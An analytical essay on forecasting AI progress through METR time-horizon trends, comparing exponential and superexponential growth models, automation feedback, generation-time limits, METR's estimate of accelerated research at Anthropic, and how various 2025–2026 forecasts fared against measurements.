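Most of those 27 months came from automation feedback, with diminishing returns accounting for about 13 and the bug for nine. The delayed start of superexponential growth added five, and uncertainty about the shrinkage added one. The effects overlap slightly. Automation feedback is also the main reason the AI Futures Project's next model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model did. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), such modeling changes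 shifted the group's views more than new evidence did.

However, the correction reflects only the errors that the forecasters accepted. They kept the superexponential shape and became more confident in it. A reader who accepts titotal's doubts about the shape would have to move the date further. In the simplified calculation above, shifting the superexponential weight to exponential growth moves it by about two more years.

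## Modelling research progress instead of calendar time

Most of the corrections to *AI 2027* concerned how much AI speeds up research rather than how hard it is to double a time horizon. A curve of time horizon against calendar date combines the two effects. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 separates them by making the horizon a function of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) and using other equations to determine how fast effective compute grows.

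### Three causes of a bend

To forecast the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project extends METR's trend, guesses what horizon the milestone requires, and converts that horizon into an amount of effective compute. It then simulates how long the leading company takes to reach that amount, which gives the date. It gives three reasons why the path may not be a straight line on METR's chart. Compute and staff may grow more slowly as companies reach limits on chips, energy, investment and recruiting, which bends the line downward. AI's help with research bends it upward. Each doubling may also need less or more progress than the one before.

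The three causes fit into one equation:

months per doubling = progress the doubling needs / progress made per month

Progress here means the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase counts the same. Input growth and automation feedback both change how much progress a company makes per month, while inherent superexponentiality changes how much progress it takes to double the time horizon. METR's chart shows only the number of months per doubling, which is the progress required for a doubling divided by the progress made per month.

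Suppose one doubling takes seven months and the fifth doubling after it takes four. Research may have moved at a constant pace while each doubling needed about 11% less progress than the last. Each doubling may instead have needed the same progress, with research now moving 1.75 times as fast. Or each may have needed 5% more progress than the last, with research now moving 2.2 times as fast. A forecaster who knows only the horizons and their dates cannot tell which of these happened, although they lead to very different forecasts.

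In December 2025, Kokotajlo considered whether the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 was an early sign of inherently superexponential growth. He leaned against it because progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, and the argument that long horizons are easier to double does not apply to those benchmarks. In his view, a common cause, such as the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning, better explained both speed-ups. He still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that time horizons had begun growing toward infinity.

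### The doubling difficulty growth factor

In the AI Futures Model, one number sets the inherent shape. The doubling difficulty growth factor, g, is

g = progress needed for one doubling / progress needed for the doubling before

If the first doubling needs an amount D, then

progress for n doublings = D (1 − g^n) / (1 − g)

or simply nD when g is 1. This is the geometric series from *AI 2027* again, with progress in place of months. Growth is superexponential in effective compute when g is below 1, exponential when g is 1, and subexponential when g is above 1. The project's central shrinkage of 8% per doubling corresponds to a g of 0.92, and Lifland's 90% probability of superexponential growth in August 2026 is a 90% probability that g is below 1.

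Suppose an AI system has an 80% horizon of one hour. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and the horizon currently doubles every four months, so the first doubling needs a 2.35-fold increase in effective compute. The table shows the total increase needed for two targets and how long that increase would take if effective compute keeps growing at the same rate.

| Growth factor | One year of work (11 doublings) | 125 years of work (18 doublings) |
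|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 600-fold, 30 months | 4,000-fold, 39 months |
| 1 | 12,000-fold, 44 months | 5 million-fold, 72 months |
| 1.08 | 1.5 million-fold, 67 months | 80 trillion-fold, 150 months |

The dates in the bottom right entry are optimistic, because no company could keep up 13-fold growth for more than twelve years without enormous new investment or help from AI. A high growth factor therefore worsens the effect of a compute slowdown.

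With a g of 0.92, an infinite horizon requires D / (1 − g), or about a 44,000-fold increase in effective compute. The singularity therefore occurs at a set level of research progress, whereas under the *AI 2027* rule it occurs on a fixed date. The singularity comes later if progress slows, and never comes if progress stops short of that level.

This explains Thomas Kwa's finding that the growth factor alone can move the model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to about 2050. A forecaster can push the date past 2050 by raising the factor further above 1. A shorter current doubling time can partly offset a less favourable growth curve. Kokotajlo's exponential case moved from 2034 to 2030 with the recent doubling time of about four months.

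Kokotajlo was not sure that the other settings should stay fixed in such a test. On a natural reading, an AI system has a horizon of X if a company is better off hiring a person for coding tasks much longer than X and using the AI for much shorter ones. An exponential trend in that horizon never produces AI that beats people at tasks of every length. Someone who expects such AI but insists on an exponential needs a different interpretation of the horizon, and probably a different requirement for the Automated Coder. The choice of growth factor therefore affects the choice of required horizon, although a sensitivity test usually changes only one of them.

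### Why the new model gave later dates

With median settings, the time-horizon model from *AI 2027* put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model put it in December 2031, although its median growth factor was also superexponential. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years' difference to weaker automation feedback. It attributes about a year each to slower projected growth in compute and staff, counting the compute that experiments need and not just labour, and updated estimates, mostly of how the horizon progresses.

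With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. The 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Most of that adjustment is unrelated to the shape of growth. A forecaster can be fairly confident that g is below 1 and still have a very wide range of dates.

### A model with no superexponential growth

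Kwa thought the horizon was too poorly defined to pin down the growth factor, and in February 2026 tried leaving it out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It tracks the share of AI research and development that AI can do, f, using two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

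f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour and C is compute, so C × S is effective compute. As AI takes over more tasks, the same people concentrate on the remaining share, 1 − f, so the first equation divides labour by that share. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β has the same role as in the compute-slowdown model. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that.

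The second equation is a logistic curve, so f approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa estimated that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute. If that step takes a 20-fold increase, in the middle of that range, going from 90% to 99% takes roughly a thousandfold increase, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%.

Each of those steps cuts the remaining human work by a factor of ten, but with an α of 0.2 it makes research only about 1.6 times as fast, because compute also limits progress. If the thousandfold increase came entirely from better software, a β of 0.6 would make further percentage gains about 63 times as hard to find. Automation alone therefore cannot keep software growing at a constant rate, so growth in compute and staff has to make up the difference.

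With compute and staff held fixed, the feedback would produce a singularity only if α × v exceeded β. In Kwa's ranges, α × v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so no combination of settings gives a singularity, and this is only partly because of the logistic curve. A steeper curve or slower diminishing returns could still make growth accelerate on the way to full automation.

Even so, Kwa's median for 99% automation was 2032. In most simulations, software was at least 1,000 times as efficient by 2035, and total research output was 300 to 3,000 times as high. Automation reached 99% after 2036 only in simulations with both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. Kwa deliberately excluded superexponential horizon growth, full automation, and any ability to replace human tasks with extra AI work on other tasks, all of which would have made the date earlier.

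This weakens the idea that early dates depend on an infinite horizon, but it does not settle the disagreement about horizons. Kwa replaced a guess about how hard doublings are with guesses about how much research AI already automated in January 2026 (25% to 50%) and how quickly that share rises. Kwa wrote the model up in about 15 hours and put little weight on the exact date. The model could hardly be tested on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

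### A minimum time for each generation

The AI Futures Model does allow feedback to run away once AI automates all of AI research. By then its main source is research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's speedup of research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations each doubling would take less time. (This ratio is separate from the growth factor, which concerns horizons before the Automated Coder.)

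Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of this kind make a singularity look too easy. They usually describe feedback with a continuous equation such as

dA/dt = k A^r

where A is capability. Capability grows exponentially if r is 1 and reaches infinity on a definite date if r is even slightly higher. But that equation assumes that every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and deploy a better system before it can work on its successor. Ord uses the term generation time for one trip around that loop.

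If every generation takes four months, only a finite number of generations fit before any date, so capability cannot reach infinity in finite time if each generation's gain is finite, however large. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to infinity. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on have a finite total. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so they never produce a singularity.

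Generation times probably have a minimum. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds (redesigning the software around a model) to months (better pretraining) to decades (a new way of making chips). The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains if nothing else changed. If generation times stop falling and each generation improves capability by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, but faster than before. Ord expects roughly this sequence: a slow exponential with human researchers, acceleration as AI takes over, a fast exponential at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

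A minimum generation time can rule out a singularity while barely changing a forecast for automated coding. Suppose each generation doubles the horizon, the first takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before until generation time reaches the minimum.

| Minimum generation time | Time for 18 doublings | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 months | After 40 months |
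| One month | 35 months | Never |
| Two months | 43 months | Never |
| Four months (no shortening) | 72 months | Never |

A minimum generation length of one month delays the 18th doubling by less than a month, because generations do not get that short until the 15th. The minimum has a much larger effect on progress after coding is automated. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a related limit to its own model by simulating the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better software. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this reduced the chance of very fast progress after coding is automated.

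Ord also distinguishes generation time from doubling time. A company might release a model every four months, with horizons 2, 4 and then 16 times as long as the previous model's. The doubling time falls from four months to two and then one, while the generation time stays at four months. Shrinking doubling times therefore do not show that a singularity is coming. In another of Ord's examples, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% produces only a quadratic curve on a logarithmic scale.

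The theorem applies to feedback in which every step adds a finite amount. The unlimited-horizon argument instead allows a single generation to jump from a finite horizon to an infinite one, even if generation times do not shrink. Ord compares METR's horizon to mean time between failures in engineering, which becomes infinite when a machine stops failing, even though the machine is not infinitely good. An infinite horizon on METR's kind of task would not imply creativity or the ability to learn on the job, and Ord doubts it would shorten generation times much.

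A forecaster can therefore accept Ord's limit on feedback and still use a growth factor below 1, because the limit would affect how quickly a company gains the effective compute it still needs, not the amount it needs.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

The first major revision of 2026, in April, kept the assumed shape of the growth curve but shortened the current doubling time. Kokotajlo cut it from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. The AI Futures Project cites the faster version 1.1 trend, new systems that kept up the pace seen since 2024, and further analysis of older results. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years of work to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

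Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new pace if doublings don't get easier. But cutting the doubling time shortens every remaining doubling. Neither change required the forecasters to believe that growth had become more superexponential.

In August the forecasters reduced their reliance on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives two reasons. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, which leads to vastly different dates. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Each forecaster then chose weights for the three methods.

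The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the extra speed at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

With so few doublings left, the shape matters much less. The 21 months become 18 if each doubling of the extra speed takes 10% less time than the last, and 25 if each takes 10% more. In the earlier example, a similar change in the growth factor spread the dates for a 125-year horizon over more than nine years. The target matters less too. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only three and a half months.

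The weak point is the measurement of current uplift. A METR study had found values of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic survey from April 2026 gave an average of 4. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Starting from that report, Kwa (2026) concluded in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagreed. If current uplift were 1.2, the simple calculation would need 6.6 doublings instead of 4.25 and put the milestone almost a year later.

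The three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement is useful because only one method relies heavily on the growth factor. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and the methods cover the same companies over the same period of fast growth. The forecasters still disagreed after weighing the methods, with overall medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for co-author Brendan Halstead, and January 2030 for Lifland.

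### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

Less than three months later, new evidence on feedback contradicted the model. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining AI research at Anthropic, with access to internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. The public part of METR's estimate uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), progress on this index since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The unreleased models make it hard to explain this as a single jump at Claude Mythos, which the released models alone might suggest.

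Epoch AI traced the earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline already includes much of that gain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the new speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

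The size of the acceleration depends on the analysis. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different treatments of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the index includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were understated, the Anthropic-only figure exaggerates the acceleration.

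Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation with a factor of 1.4 instead of a doubling gives 1.3. That would have surprised forecasters much less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The higher figure still deserves more weight than the public data alone justify, because METR also relied on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

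A 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress requires a much larger speedup of researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates what doubling the pace of progress would require. Training compute is not growing any faster, so all the extra progress has to come from algorithms, which must improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the labour speedup today is about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report.

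Even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, which has the fastest progress, the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched this speedup. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff, is February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because most simulations with a high speedup in November had faster growth than that. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this milestone would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development.

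Filtering a model this way is reasonable if its equations are right and its settings were too cautious, but less reliable if the equations are wrong, because the few surviving simulations may match the speedup for the wrong reasons. The group considered several explanations for the miss without reaching a firm conclusion. It also tried simpler methods that do not use the full model, and most put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One method extends the recent growth in research taste in a straight line, with no further speedup from automation, and gives July or September 2027.

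### What the speedup leaves open

METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that automation feedback is large, at least at one company. Whether the speedup will keep growing is less certain. If progress ran twice as fast from now on, the trend would have only a single breakpoint. Cotra points out that even sustaining that pace requires AI's contribution to keep rising, because better algorithms become harder to find while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

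None of this measures the growth factor, because faster research does not change how much progress the next doubling needs. If research runs 1.7 times as fast, every duration in the worked example shrinks by 41%. The time to a 125-year horizon becomes 23 months with a growth factor of 0.92, 42 months with a factor of 1, and 88 months with a factor of 1.08. The dates move closer together, but a forecaster still has to choose a growth factor.

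When the model uses horizons to set the requirement for the Automated Coder, a low growth factor brings full automation closer and makes a large speedup in 2026 more likely. Keeping only simulations with a large speedup will then favour low growth factors. But a shorter required horizon or a shorter current doubling time would also make a large speedup more likely. A shift in the growth factor after filtering would therefore partly reflect how the model connects these quantities, not any observation of how hard doublings are.

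A more direct test would compare horizons with an independent measure of research progress for the same systems. Public figures allow only a crude version of this test, which does not support a growth factor below 1. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best horizon doubled every 3.7 months. If progress after that ran 1.9 times as fast and every doubling needed the same amount of progress, a year would have raised the horizon from 320 minutes to over 350 hours. At the lower estimate of 1.4 times, it would have reached about 125 hours. METR's latest figure for the best systems is about 40 hours.

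Taken at face value, the newest doublings needed more progress than earlier ones. But the comparison mixes two task sets, and it sets public systems from several companies against an index that includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Index points may also translate unevenly into effective compute, and horizons have only just reached the lengths at which Lifland expected doublings to become substantially easier. For now, the faster research at Anthropic supports earlier dates through feedback. To also count it as evidence for inherent superexponentiality, a forecaster would need to show that horizons are growing faster than the research behind them.

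## Updating on new measurements

Whenever METR publishes a new time horizon, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities of the three growth shapes. The forecaster multiplies each shape's probability by the likelihood of the new measurement under that shape, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The revised probabilities depend heavily on how sure the forecaster is of the starting doubling time.

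### One update, worked through

Lifland's April 2025 weights can serve as priors: 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 45% that the doubling time stays constant, and 10% that each doubling takes 10% more time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months from March 2025, the three cases imply about 5.6, 4.4 and 3.9 doublings by November 2026, 20 months later. Over that period, the best 50% horizon rose from 60 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to about 40 hours, which is 5.3 doublings.

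Both of those horizons are uncertain. METR's error bars used to be about a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard error of half a doubling. Growth depends on two measurements, so its standard error is 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 doublings. If errors follow a bell curve, the relative likelihood of the measurement is

likelihood = e^(−(5.3 − n)^2 / (2 × 0.7^2))

where n is the number of doublings that a shape predicts.

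| Shape | Prior | Predicted doublings | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 45% | 5.6 | 0.92 | 0.416 | 65% |
| Constant | 45% | 4.4 | 0.47 | 0.213 | 33% |
| Slowing | 10% | 3.9 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 2% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.641. The probability of superexponential growth rises from 45% to 65%, a moderate gain for 20 months of data. If the standard error were twice as large, which is plausible for horizons near the top of METR's range, the probability would rise only to 51%.

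### When the starting rate is uncertain

This calculation treats the 4.5-month figure as certain, but *AI 2027* gives an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months for it. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months also gives 5.6 doublings in 20 months, so a high measurement could mean that doublings are getting shorter or that they were short from the start.

To include that uncertainty, suppose the first doubling is equally likely to take 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6 or 9 months. The table gives the predicted number of doublings by November 2026 for each combination.

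| First doubling | Speeding up | Constant | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 15.3 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.5 months | 8.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 4.5 months | 5.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 6 months | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The likelihood of each growth shape is now the average of its column, which is 0.21 for superexponential, 0.27 for exponential and 0.26 for subexponential. Multiplying these by the same priors and rescaling gives probabilities of 39%, 50% and 11%. The probability of superexponential growth is now slightly below its prior, whereas the earlier calculation raised it to 65% using the same measurement.

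Superexponential growth becomes less probable because its predictions are so spread out. Only one of its five starting rates gives a prediction within a doubling of the measured 5.3, compared with two for each of the other two shapes. Under superexponential growth, the 3.5-month start overshoots by almost three doublings and the 2.5-month start by ten.

The measurement is much stronger evidence about the rate of growth than about its shape. The probability of a nine-month first doubling falls from 20% to almost zero, while the combined probability of 3.5 and 4.5 months rises from 40% to about 91%. A forecaster who had expected nine-month doublings should change their forecast date a lot but hardly change their view of the shape.

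Automation feedback, which the *AI 2027* weights leave out, is another possible explanation. If AI sped up research 1.2-fold on average over the 20 months, a constant 4.5-month trend would also produce 5.3 doublings. METR's work at Anthropic makes such a speedup believable, but METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration there, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

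### When the explanations separate

The superexponential curve and the faster steady trend cross in November 2026 and then move apart quickly. The next table shows the 80% horizon for each, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025.

| Date | Months | 10% shorter each time, from 4.5 months | Constant 3.6 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 20 | 12 hours | 12 hours | None |
| March 2027 | 24 | 38 hours | 25 hours | 0.6 doublings |
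| September 2027 | 30 | 344 hours | 81 hours | 2.1 doublings |
| March 2028 | 36 | 9,900 hours | 256 hours | 5.3 doublings |

Assuming a standard error of 0.7 doublings, a measurement exactly on one curve in March 2027 would favor that curve over the other by only 1.4 to 1. By September 2027, such a measurement would favor it by almost 90 to 1. If the standard error were twice as large, the September ratio would be only 3 to 1, and a forecaster would have to wait until 2028 for a clear answer.

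The earlier measurements also matter, because METR's figures show only 5.3 doublings by November 2026, while a constant doubling time of 2.9 months would have produced seven. A forecaster who saw only the 344 hours in September 2027 would miss this mismatch, because the constant trend fits that measurement.

A steady doubling time of 3.6 months through 2027 would not rule out every superexponential forecast. Lifland expects doublings to become substantially easier somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. METR's latest 50% horizon implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which at 3.6 months per doubling would reach one week around August 2027 and one month around March 2028. A steady trend would count against the 10% rule well before it tested Lifland's view.

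### Which measurements would help most

The most obvious need is data on how long people take to complete long tasks. To distinguish a time horizon of 81 hours from one of 344, METR needs tasks shorter and longer than each figure. A single attempt at a 344-hour task would take one person more than two months of full-time work, and the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind METR's original paper would cover only seven such attempts. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March 2026 that colleagues might struggle to create enough new tasks of the same kind to measure horizons through the end of the year.

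Timing more people on METR's existing tasks would be cheaper and would still help, because a factor-of-two error in the estimated task lengths shifts the time horizon by a full doubling, almost twice the gap between the two curves in March 2027. METR could also release the data ErnestScribbler requested on who attempted which tasks.

Consistent scoring may bring a quicker gain. When METR moved to version 1.1, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, or 0.6 doublings, although the model had not changed. That increase is as large as the March 2027 gap. METR could avoid most of this problem by running a few older systems, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, on each new task set and applying each correction to all of them.

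Several benchmarks are useful because each task set can have its own growth curve. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and need few new ideas, is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Greenblatt puts the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies at a half to a third of the METR figure. Greenblatt attributes the longer horizon on easily checked tasks to an AI system's ability to write its own tests and keep fixing its work until they pass, which usually lets it recover from a bad decision.

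Greenblatt also thinks that growth on those tasks is already significantly superexponential. If so, this is the best example so far of the error-recovery argument in practice, though the evidence comes largely from Greenblatt's own trials and a few public demonstrations. In two of the trials, AI systems did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. Time horizons measured on a task set with more such projects would curve upward more sharply than METR's, even for the same AI systems.

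None of these would separate inherent superexponentiality from automation feedback. To do that, forecasters would need AI companies to publish each system's effective compute, or something close to it, along with its release date. They could then check whether the number of horizon doublings per tenfold increase in effective compute is rising.

### The AI 2027 line

Published forecasts show how easily people confuse the two kinds of error. In August 2025, tdo read the superexponential line on the *AI 2027* graph as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of the year. The newly released GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, and tdo called this strong evidence against the superexponential model.

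The graphed line was far too high. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 320 minutes, at the usual ratio, implies an 80% horizon of roughly an hour at the end of 2025. The line was wrong mainly because it rose too fast from the start, and the shape of the curve mattered little. It went from 15 minutes to four hours in nine months, which takes four doublings of 2.25 months each. If the first doubling had instead taken 4.5 months, the horizon after nine months would be 65 minutes under the 10% rule and 60 minutes with a constant doubling time.

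Lifland replied to tdo that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original model's central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) later found, after adjusting for version 1.1, that the 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of that path but only 0.66 times the pace of the graphed line.

The central path did much worse in 2026. On that path, the 80% horizon would have reached about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. METR's November figure implies seven to ten hours, which is three and a half to four doublings short. The path required almost seven doublings in 2026, but the horizon doubled about three times.

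This time, the path's shape caused much of the error, because the path matched the data at the start of the year but then required much shorter doublings. The miss does not refute superexponential growth in general. The AI Futures Project had picked this path because it reached a superhuman coder by March 2027, and the path included AI's help with research. The slower example in the update above uses the same 10% rule and gives 12 hours for November 2026, which is close to the measured range.

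### Grading a scenario by its pace

The AI Futures Project also graded the whole scenario, comparing events with *AI 2027*'s predictions for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other quantities. In February 2026 it put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. It then stretched the scenario's calendar to match. The period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario had placed in 2027, moved to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

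Stretching a scenario's calendar corrects its rate of growth but not the shape of its curve. If the shape is wrong, the measured pace will change from one grading to the next. Suppose a scenario starts with a 4.5-month doubling and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but in reality the doubling time stays at 4.5 months. The forecaster would grade reality at 95% of the scenario's pace after nine months, 83% after 21 months and 71% after three years. A falling percentage like this suggests that the scenario accelerates too quickly, whereas a steady 70% suggests a rate error.

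The project's own grades rose to between 70% and 90% in August 2026. However, the forecasters had dropped some older predictions, including those for the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had lagged badly, and this could explain part of the rise. The time-horizon grade alone must have fallen below 1 by November, because the central path was so far ahead by then.

One of the scenario's errors was in the starting level rather than the rate or shape of growth. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, AI's speedup of software research was behind schedule partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of what that speedup was when the scenario began. A starting estimate that is too high makes progress look behind schedule even if the growth rate is as predicted.

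### Forecasts that were too slow

ryan_greenblatt made the opposite mistake in August, the same month as tdo's post. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025 but expected it to lengthen to 170 days over the next two years, because the data seemed consistent with a single jump at o3 followed by a return towards the historical rate. On that basis, the 50% horizon would reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028.

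Starting from GPT-5's 137-minute horizon, a 170-day doubling time gives a horizon of about 15 hours in November 2026, compared with METR's figure of 40 hours. Almost half of the gap, measured in doublings, comes from the change in scoring, because the same forecast gives 24 hours when it starts from GPT-5's higher version 1.1 horizon. The rest comes from the forecast's doubling time being too long. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach two weeks around March 2027, ten months earlier than forecast.

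Greenblatt's view of the shape of the growth curve has held up better on METR's tasks. In August 2025, Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that superexponential growth would halve the expected doubling time, to an average of 85 days, before AI reached an 80% horizon of one month. Greenblatt put Kokotajlo's probability at about 35%. Since GPT-5, the doubling time has averaged 114 days using GPT-5's original horizon estimate, or 134 days using the revised one. The forecast can't be settled yet because the 80% horizon is still far below a month.

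By early 2026 Greenblatt had reversed course, estimating that time horizons had doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025 and raising the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The forecast's growth curve also changed shape, but only for easily checked software tasks, where superexponential growth had started earlier than Greenblatt's median guess.

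Cotra's forecast for 2026 had a similar problem with the rate. In a January post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median prediction of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend suggested somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little because recent growth might be faster. Growth from Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 49 minutes to the 24-hour median implies a doubling time of 5.7 months.

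Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 came out with a time horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of the original range. It is 0.7 doublings above the January median and 1.3 below 100 hours, so the first forecast is closer so far, though METR's year-end results could change that. Steady exponential growth from Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.6 months, would have given about 48 hours by November.

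The March correction shows how much one noisy measurement can change a forecast. Cotra's January trend implied a horizon of about six and a half hours for a system released when Opus 4.6 was. Twelve hours is 0.9 doublings higher, which is only about one standard error because the error bars on Opus 4.6 were so wide. Cotra said not to take the number literally and relied more on other evidence, including the long tasks that Opus 4.6 had completed and the web browser and C compiler that AI agents had built. The browser and compiler projects had very precise specifications, though, and Cotra thought agents' horizons on such work were already much longer than on METR's tasks.

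A panel of experts, professional-level forecasters and members of the public predicted even slower growth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked them to predict the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The longest in April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among the experts, 3.5 among the forecasters and 3 among the public. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original headline rate. The horizon has since reached at least twice the experts' forecast.

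The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of well over two years, so their answers suggest slow growth at first and then a sharp slowdown. Medians from separate questions may not describe one consistent path. However, eight hours is already within the range implied by METR's latest measurement. The panel underestimated the growth rate and was probably also wrong to expect a sharp slowdown.

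### A question about the doubling time itself

The AI 2026 Forecasting Survey, run by the forecasting site AI Digest, asked directly for the doubling time. The survey calculates it by taking every system that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons, and converting the slope into months. As of Opus 4.6, the result was 3.7 months. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* Traders there put 29% on times longer than 4.5 months and split the rest almost evenly between under 3 months, 3 to 3.5, 3.5 to 4, and 4 to 4.5.

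The question will not resolve until after December 31. If METR's figure of 3.6 months holds under the survey's rule, the traders' middle estimate of just under four months will have been nearly right about the growth rate. One trader was badly wrong about the shape of the growth curve, writing that doubling times were "obviously, predictably, and observably decreasing" and that unlimited horizons by the end of the year would not be a surprise.

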